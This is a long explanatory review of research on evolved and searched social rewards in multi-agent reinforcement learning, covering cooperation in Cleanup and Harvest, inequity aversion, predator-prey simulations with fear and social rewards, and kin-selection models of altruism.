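Learning agents often fail to do what is best by their own reward function. Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, simulated groups of five Q-learners that repeatedly chose whether to contribute 1 to a common project. Each contribution gave every member 0.9, so contributing left an agent 0.1 worse off. With a high learning rate and a low discount factor, the agents still contributed 85% of the time after 500 rounds. Their choices were partly random, but equally random agents with accurate estimates of each option's value would have contributed only about 45% of the time. Each agent's payoff depended mainly on what the others did, so the agents probably credited their own contributions with rewards that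 came from other agents' contributions. Cooperation among learners is therefore weak evidence that they have a reward for cooperating.

Random choices also change the conclusion that selection can't determine w in the helping game. Suppose agents have accurate estimates but choose as randomly as Mintz and Fu's agents. An agent with a w of 0.35 helps 52% of the time, since helping is worth only 0.05 more to it than not helping. An agent with a w of 0.8 helps 94% of the time. If r is 0.5, selection favours the larger weight, and would favour an even larger one. If r is 0.2, selfish agents help by accident 12% of the time, and selection favours a negative weight that prevents these accidents. A search could therefore produce a reward that looks hostile but only compensates for a noisy learner.

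Selection may act before behaviour has settled. Population-based training, for example, can discard an agent that helps others before its partners have learned to respond. The set of candidate rewards also limits which preferences can emerge.

A learning agent usually can't see another agent's reward function and has to infer it from behaviour, so commitment requires giving up more payoff. In the example with offers of 5 or 1, the partner loses 1 each time it refuses a low offer and gains 4 each time it receives a fair offer instead of a low one. If proposers need 20 refusals to learn, the partner needs five fair offers to recover the loss. Proposers must also be able to tell the partner apart from selfish agents, or selfish agents will get fair offers too.

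Mimicry is a further problem, because an agent that only appears to hate unfair offers is treated as fairly as one that does, but can still accept a low offer. Alger and Weibull note the argument that signs such as blushing are reliable because they are hard to control, but they regard the coexistence of honest agents and mimics as an open question. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes two changes to the indirect evolutionary models that undermine the stability of caring about others' payoffs. Whether these changes matter in practice may depend on how hard the alternative strategies are to learn and carry out.

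The assumption of fixed pairing still holds when agents learn, unless they can choose or avoid partners. In simulations, the researcher often sets the degree of assortment, sometimes without intending to. DeepMind's capture-the-flag system compared teams of two copies of one agent, which in effect set the degree of assortment, r, at 1 between teammates. When r is 1, selection favours any help that raises a teammate's fitness by more than it lowers the helper's.

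In a small population, a distaste for unfair offers can spread even if other agents can't see who has it. Alger and Weibull describe a model in which agents divide 2 units, and every agent proposes once and responds once. Suppose everyone offers 0.1 and keeps 1.9, and only one agent refuses such offers. The refuser loses 0.1 by refusing. Each of the others loses 1.9 if it happens to propose to the refuser. The refuser doesn't face this risk, because it never meets itself. With fewer than 20 agents, the others lose more on average than the refuser does. With 30, the number in the capture-the-flag system, their average loss is about two-thirds of the refuser's.

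Finally, payoffs can affect an agent's ability to reproduce in more complicated ways. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) started with 16,384 short programs made of random bytes, which evolved to reproduce by overwriting their partners' code. Every instruction used energy, and programs with more energy ran faster. A program could steal energy from its partner, but 20% of the stolen energy was lost. In a single encounter, a program that stole gained more energy than one that didn't, yet evolution kept theft rare even when partners met at random.

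This doesn't contradict Hamilton's rule. Stealing drained the energy that both programs needed to run, so a program that stole could fail to finish copying itself. Not stealing was therefore partly in its own interest. These programs also had no reward function, and the ones that didn't steal still overwrote their partners. Assortment did matter when some programs received more energy than others. Populations whose members interacted only with neighbours kept their energy and complexity, while those with random partners declined into simpler programs with less energy.

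## Searched rewards in social dilemma games

If agents meet at random and can't see each other's preferences, theory predicts that selection will favour selfish ones. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) tested this with learning agents in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. An outer search chose a reward function that could depend on how other agents were doing, and the agents used it to learn two video games in which selfish play leaves the group worse off. Whether the search produced a cooperative reward depended on who played with whom and whose success counted as fitness.

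### Cleanup and Harvest

Both games place five agents on a grid for 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only the 15-by-15 block of squares around it and gets a reward of 1 for every apple it eats.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a river some distance away. Apples grow more slowly as the waste increases and stop growing once it covers 40% of the river. Every game starts just past this point, so nobody can eat until someone leaves the field and cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent does better by staying among the apples as long as others clean.

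Harvest calls for restraint instead of work. The chance that an apple grows back on an empty square depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 or more | 5% |

When agents eat a patch down from three apples to one, apples regrow there at a tenth of the rate, and if they eat the last apple, the patch never recovers. But if one agent leaves that apple, another may eat it.

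In both games, an agent can also fire a beam that fines another agent. This costs the user 1 and the target 50.

### A hand-designed dislike of inequality

A year before the evolutionary experiments, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, got agents to cooperate in both games with a reward that they took from economics. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, had proposed that some people dislike being worse off than others and also, usually less strongly, dislike being better off. Person i, who receives xᵢ in a group of n people, has the utility:

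Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The sums run over everyone else in the group. The α term grows with how far others are ahead, and the β term with how far they are behind. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt. Suppose α is 5, β is 0.05, and someone with 4 apples is grouped with four people who have 8, 4, 4 and 0. The envy term, due to the person with 8, is 5/4 × 4 = 5, and the guilt term, due to the person with none, is 0.05/4 × 4 = 0.05. The utility is 4 − 5 − 0.05 = −1.05.

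Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α. In a group of two, someone who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 doesn't mind whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other person. Someone who is behind and has an α of 4 will give up a dollar to make the other person lose $1.25.

The formula compares final payoffs, but agents in a video game eat apples at different moments. Hughes and colleagues therefore had each agent compare smoothed rewards, which are running totals that fade with time, and applied the penalties at every step. They got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. Even with this small β, the total penalty for eating an apple can exceed the apple's reward of 1. If the totals fade by 2.5% per step, as they did in the later evolutionary experiments, an agent that eats one apple while nobody else eats anything loses 0.05 on that step,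 slightly less on the next, and about 2 altogether.

Guilt and envy helped in different games. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the guilt term kept the river clean, and two of the five regularly did a lot of the cleaning. Cleaning is the quickest way for such an agent to reduce its guilt, because it grows apples for others to eat. Envy didn't help, since fining others doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent in a group of five was enough to preserve the apples. It fined agents that took too many, and they learned to take fewer, but the group lost a large part of its reward to fines. Guilt avoided this loss, but it worked only if most of the group had it, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones.

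When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, the benefit disappeared. Stripping a patch of apples does harm that shows up much later, and the agents had trouble learning that connection. An immediate penalty for overeating meant they didn't need to learn it. These signals therefore changed what each agent was rewarded for and also made up for its difficulty in learning from delayed consequences.

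Hughes and colleagues chose the reward's formula and tuned its two weights, so their experiment doesn't show whether evolution would produce a dislike of inequality in learning agents.

### Evolving the reward

Wang and colleagues replaced the formula with a small neural network and let an outer search set its weights. An agent's total reward was:

total reward = reward from the game + v₁ × max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ × max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

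Here f is a list of the five players' smoothed rewards, with the agent's own always first. Each smoothed reward is 0.975 times its value one step earlier plus the reward the player has just received. Each of the two hidden units multiplies the five smoothed rewards by its own five weights (w), adds the results and its own constant (b), and replaces a negative total with zero. The weights v₁ and v₂ determine how much each unit adds to or subtracts from the reward. The network therefore has only 14 adjustable numbers.

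The population had 50 agents. The system repeatedly drew five of them for a game and ran 500 games in parallel. Within each game, agents learned from their total reward, while fitness counted only apples minus points lost to fines. The outer loop was population-based training, so agents inherited skills as well as rewards. Mutations raised or lowered a reward weight by 0.1. Unlike the percentage changes in the capture-the-flag system, these could turn a positive weight negative, so the search could produce an agent whose reward fell when others succeeded.

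Wang and colleagues varied which agents had which reward network and how agents were grouped. They formed some groups at random and others from agents with similar records of cooperation, a strong form of assortment. In Cleanup, the record was how many steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last game. In Harvest, it was how far the agent's return fell below the group's average, so an agent that was just bad at finding apples would also count as cooperative.

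| Reward network | Partners | Fitness of the network | Group's return in Cleanup | Group's return in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | – | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Similar record | – | About 0 | About 400 |
| One per agent | Random | Agent's own return | About 0 | Somewhat above 400 |
| One per agent | Similar record | Agent's own return | High | High |
| One for the whole group | Random | Group's return | High | High |

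A group in Harvest gets 400 if everyone eats as fast as possible. The high returns were about as good as those of the hand-designed inequity-averse agents.

The results with separate reward networks fit the theory of assortment well, since groups succeeded only when cooperators played mostly with each other. But grouping cooperators did not help agents without a reward network. An agent that happened to clean still got no reward for it, so learning presumably led it back to collecting apples before selection could favour it. In these games, assortment therefore helped only when agents inherited something that learning would not erase.

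Wang and colleagues also tried giving the network each player's expected future reward instead of its recent reward. When the whole group shared one network, this did better than having no network but generally worse than using recent rewards. It was also less stable, probably because agents have to learn to predict their rewards before the predictions can help others.

### What the evolved rewards contained

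In Cleanup, one of the two output weights, v₁ and v₂, ended up close to zero in the best shared networks, so the output depended almost entirely on one hidden unit. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that this game may need a more complex reward that also keeps others from taking too many apples.

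An invented example shows how two opposed units could do this. Suppose both add up everyone's recent rewards. One adds this total to the agent's reward, and the other subtracts twice any amount above 10. The agent's reward then rises as the group eats more, peaks when the total reaches 10, and falls after that, so the agent would prefer that others eat, but not too fast.

Neither result amounts to a dislike of inequality. The weights inside the hidden units were mostly positive, including in Cleanup, where the intrinsic reward came from one unit. A unit like that adds the players' rewards together and can't compare them. In Harvest, subtracting one unit from the other could produce a comparison if the two weighted the agent's own reward differently, but the signs of the output weights don't show whether they did. In any case, the network couldn't represent the full Fehr-Schmidt formula, which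 compares the agent separately with each of the four other players, because two hidden units can't make four separate comparisons. The results therefore didn't answer the question that Hughes and colleagues had left open.

The evolved reward for Harvest also worked differently from envy. Groups with the shared network based on recent rewards fined each other less than agents with separate networks did, and their returns were very equal. They seem to have learned restraint mostly from the reward itself, without an agent to police them. In Cleanup, returns were less equal even when the group did well. This makes sense if agents are rewarded for the group's apples regardless of who eats them, because their reward then doesn't depend on who does the cleaning.

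### How much of the cooperation did the search discover?

The most successful condition with random partners gave every agent in a game the same reward network and selected networks by the whole group's return, which built cooperation into the outer objective. If a network led an agent to clean, every apple that resulted counted toward the network's score, including apples that other agents ate.

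Sharing the network is enough to do this, even without an explicit decision to reward groups. If all five players share a network and we score it by their average return, its score is one fifth of the group's return. The players are clones with respect to the reward network, so r in Hamilton's rule is 1. No game ever includes a rival network that could exploit it. The experiment confirms that selection favours social rewards under these conditions even when agents must learn complicated behaviour, but it doesn't show such rewards emerging among competitors.

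The search had to find a reward that would lead to a high group return while the agents' policies were still selected for their own returns. In Cleanup, it found something close to a reward for the group's success, which a designer might have tried first. Wang and colleagues didn't compare their networks with that simple reward, so it is hard to know how much the search added. The reward for Harvest is less obvious, so it is better evidence that a search can find something useful.

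They instead interpret the shared network as a cultural norm. A norm can spread because groups that follow it do well, even if following it gives individuals no advantage within their group. They also compare the network to plasmids, pieces of DNA that bacteria can pick up from each other and that sometimes make them cooperate. Both comparisons fit the model better than ordinary inheritance, because the reward networks evolved in a population of their own and moved freely between agents. But this makes the result less relevant to instinct. An animal inherits the genes for its innate rewards along with its other genes. The condition with separate networks is closest to this, and it produced cooperation only when cooperators played together. And if the shared network is a norm, the model assumes that people come to find following their group's norms rewarding, which a theory of social instincts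 should explain.

The agents also had perfect information about one another's rewards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and suggest replacing it with something like smiles and frowns, which can be unclear or deceptive. Because this information was provided, the search only had to find how agents should value one another's rewards, not how they could detect them.

### Working out how others are doing

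*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes agents' direct access to others' rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. It then applies the same predictor to what another agent sees and does, to estimate the reward it would have received in the other's place. This estimate goes into a standard social reward. The researchers designed the social rewards and tuned their weights, so only the estimate is learned.

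The agents learned to cooperate in Cleanup, in a seven-player version of Harvest, and in Escape Room, where some agents must lose reward to pull a lever so that others can leave. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards did better than those with true rewards, and their poorest member received more than twice as much. The difference seems to come from an extra term that estimates how well the other agent will do from its current position. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor if we count only the apples it has eaten, although more are about to grow. With true rewards and a strong guilt term, the agents stopped eating altogether.

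This still assumes good information, because during training each agent received everything the others saw and did. When agents could see only their own part of the map, the estimates stayed accurate, but the term for future success misled the agents, and the inequity-averse ones stopped cooperating. A simpler benevolent preference, which favours actions that benefit others, still worked when the researchers applied it directly to the policy update.

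The comparisons with true rewards also help interpret the evolved networks. The most productive group in Cleanup had a hand-designed reward that added others' average smoothed reward to the agent's own. It collected 1,530 apples per game, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest got nothing. This supports the conclusion that finding others' rewards rewarding is enough in Cleanup, but such a reward doesn't account for how the apples and the work are divided. The inequity-averse group with estimated rewards collected about 12% fewer apples but divided both almost equally.

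In Harvest, simple benevolence with true rewards also did far better than selfishness, although nearly all the extra apples went to one agent. This is evidence against the idea that Harvest needs two opposed terms, at least for a high total. Inequity aversion with true rewards, which had preserved the apples in 2018, now led to a group return of −1,935, as agents almost stopped harvesting or fined one another. The learning algorithm and the number of players had changed, so this isn't a straightforward failure to replicate, but it suggests that envy's success depends on details of the learner and the game.

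### Searches for other kinds of reward

Several other projects search for rewards in groups of agents, but the rewards they find aren't always social. *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) extended the theory of optimal rewards to teams. Two agents shared a reward for gathering food and a penalty whenever their shelter was broken. Each was also rewarded for visiting places it hadn't been to recently, and a gradient search set the weight of this reward separately for each agent.

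In most runs, one weight became slightly positive and the other slightly negative. The agent with the positive weight went looking for food, and the other stayed at the shelter to repair it. The search found rewards for exploring or staying put, and neither depends on how the other agent is doing. The agents also faced no dilemma, since they shared a goal. With deeper planning, agents that had only the team reward divided the work just as well, so the extra reward compensated for limited foresight.

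Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, likewise start with a common goal, which comes from the designer rather than the search. The team has several objectives, and the designer decides how much each matters to the team as a whole. As the agents learn, meta-gradients adjust the weight each agent gives to each objective, according to how this affects the team's later performance. In a team of delivery drones, for example, one drone might come to give more weight to speed and another to saving energy.

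Agents can also make cooperation rewarding for one another. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a second neural network that rewards other agents for their actions. After the recipients have learned from these rewards, the giver calculates how the change in their behaviour affected its own return and subtracts the rewards it gave. It then updates its reward-giving network with a meta-gradient that passes through the recipients' learning.

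On small Cleanup maps with two agents, one became a full-time cleaner, while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected nearly as many apples as a centrally controlled pair, and more than a pair with the hand-designed inequity aversion. The incentives are found by search rather than designed, but the agent gives them because this gets it more apples, not out of concern for the cleaner. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary learner, an agent that could give incentives rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself. The incentives also change within a single lifetime, so they are more like wages than an inherited drive.

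The newest searches use language models and may not involve a reward function for the agents at all. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as the outer loop, which repeatedly rewrote the instructions, feedback and helper code for a second language model that wrote a program to play Cleanup. The goal was to raise the total return of the game's ten agents in some runs and the return of the worst-off agent in others.

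All four runs with the goal of helping the worst-off agent produced an explicit fairness mechanism, usually a rota for cleaning. None of the four runs with the goal of the highest total return produced one. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs, the worst-off agent's average return was 290 in the runs with the fairness goal and −211 in the others, while the total differed by only 1%. But Gallego chose the two goals, and one program controlled all ten agents, so no agent could free-ride. The rota solved a scheduling problem, and we can learn little from it about what a self-interested agent would want.

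An earlier, hand-designed version of this kind of system shows that information about others can help even when its use isn't rewarded. In Gallego's *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), the language model was instructed to maximise the average reward per agent. Adding measures such as equality to the feedback after each attempt made Gemini's programs for Cleanup 54% more productive. A low reward could mean that too few agents were cleaning or too many, and the extra measures helped to distinguish the two.

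### Cooperation without a social reward

All the social rewards in Cleanup and Harvest address the failure of selfish learners to cooperate. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found a way for selfish learners to cooperate in a simpler game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents played 100 rounds, and each received only its own payoff. Their neural networks could use the full history of the game so far, so an agent could adapt to its partner during a game without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning.

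The learners came to cooperate with each other when they played a mix of partners and weren't told which kind they had. In half its games, an agent played another learner. In the other half, it played a simple program with randomly set probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Learners ended up defecting if they played only other learners or knew from the start who their partner was.

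Weis and colleagues traced the cause in three steps:

1. Agents that practised with many different programs learned to work out a partner's strategy during the game and respond in the way that paid best.
2. This made them vulnerable. A new agent that trained against one of these adaptable agents learned to extort it, which means behaving so that the victim does best by cooperating even though the extorter takes the larger share.
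3. When two extorters met, each put pressure on the other to cooperate. Both became more cooperative during the game, and further training reinforced this.

Agents therefore don't need a social reward to learn to cooperate, at least in this game. But this kind of pressure is easier to apply to one partner than to four, because an agent that stops cleaning in Cleanup punishes everyone, including those who clean. Fines can target a single offender, but the agents would have to learn to use them that way, and Weis and colleagues tested only the two-player game.

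The result also suggests that an outer search might not favour a social reward if agents learn with more varied partners. Wang and colleagues' selfish agents had memory and could have adapted to their partners during a game, but those partners all came from the same population of learners. If more varied partners had taught the agents to put pressure on one another, a social reward would have had less to add. It could then be another reward that makes up for a learner's limits, although it might still help agents cooperate sooner or with partners they will never meet again.

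Cooperation alone is therefore poor evidence of a social reward. A better test is what an agent does when its partner can't respond. Hughes and colleagues built such a test, a game called Dictate apples, in which two agents are in separate rooms and one has all the apples. The agent with the apples can press a button that sends those it has left to the other agent, which can do nothing in return. An agent that had learned to cooperate only under pressure would have no reason to press the button. Selfish agents didn't press it, but agents with the guilt term often did.

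## Rewards that evolve in simulated populations with birth and death

In Cleanup and Harvest, researchers decided whose success counted as fitness, and this largely determined whether cooperative rewards appeared. Other simulations don't score agents. Agents that gather enough energy reproduce, agents that run out of it die, and a reward function spreads if the agents that inherit it leave more descendants than the rest. The researcher still sets the conditions, such as how much energy food contains and how much a birth uses, but doesn't specify what a successful agent should be like.

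### Inherited goals and inherited habits

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman built an early simulation of this kind, which Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. Agents moved around a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. An agent that had stored enough energy could reproduce by copying its own genes with mutations or by mixing them with those of a nearby agent.

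Each agent had two neural networks. The evaluation network took in what the agent could see and how much energy it had, and rated how good the situation was with a number. Its weights stayed fixed for life. The action network chose where to move, and its weights changed as the agent learned. After each step, the agent used the change in its evaluation as its reward. The genes specified the evaluation network and the starting weights of the action network, so offspring could inherit a goal (it is good to be near food), a habit (move towards food), or both.

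The evaluation network resembles an inherited value function more than a reward for eating, because an agent gets a positive signal as soon as it moves closer to food. Inheriting this function can work across generations only because the agent recognises food on sight and doesn't need to inherit knowledge of where the food is.

Ackley and Littman compared how long populations took to go extinct. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, while those that only evolved died out much sooner. Because the first two results were similar, survival times are weak evidence that the evolved evaluations helped.

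The genes provide better evidence. When a gene matters for survival, selection removes most mutations in it, so it varies little across the population. In early generations, the genes for evaluating nearby food varied less than those for the starting habits. Later, this pattern reversed. By then, agents were born with a tendency to approach food, so they no longer needed the evaluation genes to learn it.

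Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which learning helps a trait become innate. Animals that have only part of a useful trait can learn the rest and survive, which gives selection time to build in more of it. Hinton and Nowlan had demonstrated the effect with simulated networks of 20 connections, for which only one setting in about a million was correct. Evolution without learning never found it. When each network could make 1,000 random guesses about the connections its genes left open, networks with partly correct genes sometimes succeeded, and evolution eventually produced some that were correct from birth. Mitchell and Forrest add that if learning is too easy, there is little pressure to make a trait innate. They note that nobody had fully analysed the effect in Ackley and Littman's simulation or measured its strength.

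The reversal matters for any search that passes on both trained policies and rewards, as the outer loops for capture the flag and Cleanup did. Agents may first learn a behaviour from a reward, which then drifts once later agents inherit the behaviour itself. The reward's final value would then be weak evidence of why the behaviour evolved.

### A model with energy, hazard and birth

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, avoided this problem by giving every newborn a random policy. Only the reward weights pass from parent to child. The agents are circles in a walled two-dimensional world, which they move through by applying force on their left and right sides. At each step, an agent's energy changes as follows:

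change in energy = food eaten − cost of movement − basic metabolism

Its energy, e, and its age, t, then determine its chances of dying and reproducing. The details differ slightly between this study and a later one, but the two functions have roughly this form:

chance of death = κ₁ / (1 + α₁ exp(β₁e)) + α₂ exp(β₂t)

chance of reproducing = κ₂ / (1 + exp(ζ − β₃e))

The other letters are constants. The first function is the hazard function. Its first term is the risk of starvation, which falls as energy rises, and its second is the risk of dying of old age. The birth function follows an S-shaped curve, so reproduction is very unlikely below a certain level of energy. In the 2024 study, a parent gives 40% of its energy to its child, which appears nearby.

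The reward function has two inherited weights:

reward = w_food × food eaten + 0.01 × w_move × force used

The weights start close to zero and mutate at every birth. During its life, each agent learns to get more of this reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A run lasts about 10 million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

The reward function had only two weights, one for food and one for movement. In all five runs, nearly every agent at the end had a positive food weight, usually above 4. The movement weight became slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, but strongly positive in the other two, even though the selection pressure was the same. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a liking for movement helps newborns because it gives them a reason to explore before they have ever eaten. It probably wastes energy in adults that already know how to find food.

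Rewards evolved much less when survival was easy. In a smaller arena with the same food supply, agents lived for 120,668 steps on average, compared with 6,310 in the standard one. Their weights for food rarely became large, and their weights for movement showed no trend. Concentrating the food in the centre also made survival easier, and the rewards barely evolved. But when the food patch moved to another corner after every 1,000 items eaten, agents lived about as long as in the standard arena, and the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

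A simulation of this kind has to be hard enough for selection to act but easy enough for the population to survive, which leaves little room to increase the difficulty. When Kanagawa and Doya doubled the energy used by movement, all ten test populations died out within about a million steps.

They also added a food with a fifth of the usual energy and, in separate runs, a poisonous one. The weights for these foods were less stable than the weight for normal food. A social drive may be similarly slow to stabilize under selection if it makes only a small difference to survival.

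### Fear and company among prey

Kanagawa and Doya (2025) added a second species in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*. Prey eat food, and predators eat prey and gain 60% of their stored energy. Both species inherit reward weights but learn their behaviour from scratch. An animal can't learn from being eaten, so its fear of predators may well have to come from selection.

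Each agent's reward now has four terms:

reward = w_eat × items eaten + 0.01 × w_act × force used + 0.1 × w_prey × closeness of nearest prey + 0.1 × w_pred × closeness of nearest predator

Force is measured relative to its maximum. Closeness is 1 when the other animal is touching the agent and 0 when none is in range of the agent's sensors, which cover a 120-degree arc in front of it. Kanagawa and Doya call a negative w_pred in prey "fear" and a positive w_prey a "social reward".

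Suppose a prey animal has a w_eat of 10, a w_prey of 20 and a w_pred of −30. Eating one item gives it a reward of 10. Another prey animal at a closeness of 0.5 gives it a reward of 1 per step, so ten steps near that animal give the same reward as eating one item. A predator at the same closeness gives it a reward of −1.5 per step. Doubling all the weights would leave the animal's best policy unchanged, so the weights are informative only relative to one another.

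The researchers ran the simulation for 10.24 million steps with each of five random seeds, starting with 150 prey and 10 predators. Each run took about 40 hours on a powerful graphics processor. The prey went through 473 to 501 generations and the predators through only 47 to 59, so selection had far fewer chances to shape the predators' rewards.

Prey evolved positive rewards for eating and moving and, in most runs, for seeing other prey. Fear of predators was the dominant trait in three runs. In the other two, seeds 2 and 4, most prey found it rewarding to see a predator, and these populations also had a strong social reward. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that grouping protected these prey well enough to make individual avoidance unnecessary.

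In seed 1, the two strategies could be compared within one population because the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. Prey in the first lineage mostly had a positive weight for predators and lived in larger groups. Prey in the second had negative weights for both predators and other prey, were more often alone, and turned more sharply when a predator was near. The second lineage overtook the first between 8 and 9 million steps. Similar splits appeared under the other seeds.

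Kanagawa and Doya describe the outcome in seed 1 as coexistence in their analysis but as replacement in their conclusion, and we can't tell from one run which it was. They suspect that a strategy can succeed by being different from the majority's. If so, the best reward function for prey changes as the population changes.

The fear may also be less than it seems. Since the sensors point forward, prey can stop the negative reward just by turning until the predator is out of view. Turning away is a sensible start to an escape, but avoidance was measured by how sharply prey turned, which doesn't show that they then fled.

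### When fear and the social reward grew stronger

Kanagawa and Doya then varied how easily predators could catch prey by changing the width of their mouths, meaning the part of the body that has to touch the prey. In separate runs, they varied how quickly food grew back. They also replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls that cost an agent 10 units of energy on contact. These were the results for prey:

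| Condition | Average prey | Average predators | Reward for seeing the danger | Reward for seeing other prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 349 | 23 | Negative in most runs | Positive in most runs |
| Predators with small mouths | 398 | 23 | Less negative than with large mouths | Lower than with large mouths |
| Predators with large mouths | 331 | 22 | More negative | Higher |
| Less food | 375 | 19 | Similar to standard | More often negative |
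| More food | 342 | 25 | Mostly positive | Less often negative |
| Pitfalls, no predators | 424 | – | Positive in every run | Negative in every run |

Prey therefore evolved stronger fear and a stronger social reward when predators hunted better. The reward for eating also fell when predators had large mouths, so fear and company mattered more relative to food. When food was scarce, more prey disliked company, presumably because neighbours compete for food. Scarcity hardly changed fear, perhaps because there were also fewer predators.

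The results for the food supply are less certain than they look. The researchers used only 5 of the 13 runs with more food because populations often went extinct. The surviving populations may have had unusual rewards, so the prey's lack of fear in this condition may partly reflect which populations survived.

The agents evolved no fear of pitfalls, and even came to find them rewarding. Food often collected around the pitfalls, and an agent with plenty of energy could survive three or four falls, so going near them was often worth the risk. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting, lethality and growing predator numbers all strengthen the need for fear. But the pitfalls differed from the predators in all these respects, and also attracted food, so the experiment doesn't show which difference matters. Making the food more dangerous to collect might have been enough to produce fear of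 a stationary object.

The pitfall runs, which had no predators, are a control for the social reward. In every one of them, agents came to dislike the sight of one another. This suggests that the liking for company in the other runs was a response to predators and not a side effect of how the agents moved or learned.

Most predators also evolved a seemingly social reward for seeing other predators, which makes sense if following another hunter leads to prey. In most runs with large mouths, they evolved a *negative* reward for eating. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this reluctance to eat keeps the predators from wiping out their food supply. In one run they excluded, the predators had high rewards for eating and for seeing prey shortly before the prey population collapsed and the predators starved.

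This resembles the restraint that keeps apples growing in Harvest, but it may have a simpler explanation. Predators with wide mouths catch many prey by bumping into them, so selection on their reward for eating may be weak, as it was for food in the small arena.

### Attraction to company is not care

The social reward in these simulations depends only on how close the nearest visible prey is. It is the same whether that animal is healthy or starving, and it doesn't change if a predator eats the animal and another takes its place.

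A reward for another's welfare would depend on how the other is doing. Suppose a prey animal with a strong social reward is next to a starving neighbour, with one food item left within reach. Eating the item gives the animal its food reward without reducing its social reward, as long as the neighbour stays in view. An animal that cared about its neighbour would have a reason to leave the food. It would also be better off if a neighbour it couldn't see found food, whereas an animal attracted to company would not.

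Attraction to company can evolve even when it harms an animal's neighbours. If a predator can catch only one member of a group at a time, an animal is safer in the group partly because the predator may catch another member instead.

An animal that wants company might learn to keep its last companion alive if it could foresee the companion's death and prevent it. But agents in the predator-prey simulation can't feed or heal one another, and their rewards can't depend on another agent's energy. Care therefore had no chance to evolve there, so its absence isn't evidence that selection disfavours it.

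### The search for evolved care

No study has evolved a parental reward in learning agents. This gap is notable because theory predicts a reward for helping most clearly in the case of offspring, who carry copies of their parents' genes and often depend on others for food. In Kanagawa and Doya's 2024 model, parents support their young, but the researchers fixed the contribution at 40% of the parent's energy, so selection couldn't change it.

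The closest result concerns inherited behaviour. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that can eat, reproduce and feed their young. They made it harder for infants to survive to adulthood without changing conditions for adults. They hypothesised that parents would feed more, and favour their own offspring more, when the benefit to the infant exceeded the loss to the parent by a larger margin. To estimate the benefit, they compared the lifespans of fed and unfed infants.

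Feeding evolved without anyone rewarding it. But the outer loop selected the neural networks that choose actions, so parents may have inherited only the feeding behavior, as the food-sharing robots inherited the sharing behavior.

A reward that depends on genes is the opposite case, because it includes concern for others but didn't evolve. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each agent an abstract genotype, a short list of numbers, and defined its reward as:

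reward for agent i = own payoff + Σ h(i, j) × payoff of agent j

The sum runs over the other agents, and h is the proportion of positions at which two genotypes match. For example, agents with genotypes 1111 and 1110 match at three of four positions, so each values the other's payoff at three-quarters of its own. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating then gives an agent more reward than defecting when Hamilton's rule holds with h in place of relatedness.

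They tested this reward on Q-learners. In one experiment, 64 agents, each with a different genotype, all played each other. The agents could recognise their opponents but not see their genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them was above the predicted threshold. Without the genetic reward, they always defected. In a second experiment, agents couldn't recognise anyone, and they cooperated more often when they mostly met members of their own community, who all shared a genotype. Some cooperation occurred there even without the genetic reward.

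These results confirm that learners can act on the reward, but the match with Hamilton's rule follows from the formula. Selection played no part, because the genotypes didn't change and agents with successful ones didn't reproduce.

It isn't clear that selection would favour this reward either. When each position has two equally common variants, two unrelated agents match at half of the positions by chance, so an agent would value an average stranger half as much as itself. Relatedness in Hamilton's rule counts only similarity above the population average, which makes it zero for an average stranger. If the benefit of helping is three times its cost, each of the 64 agents would help 41 of the other 63. In a population with births and deaths, a mutant that cared only about close relatives might well do better.

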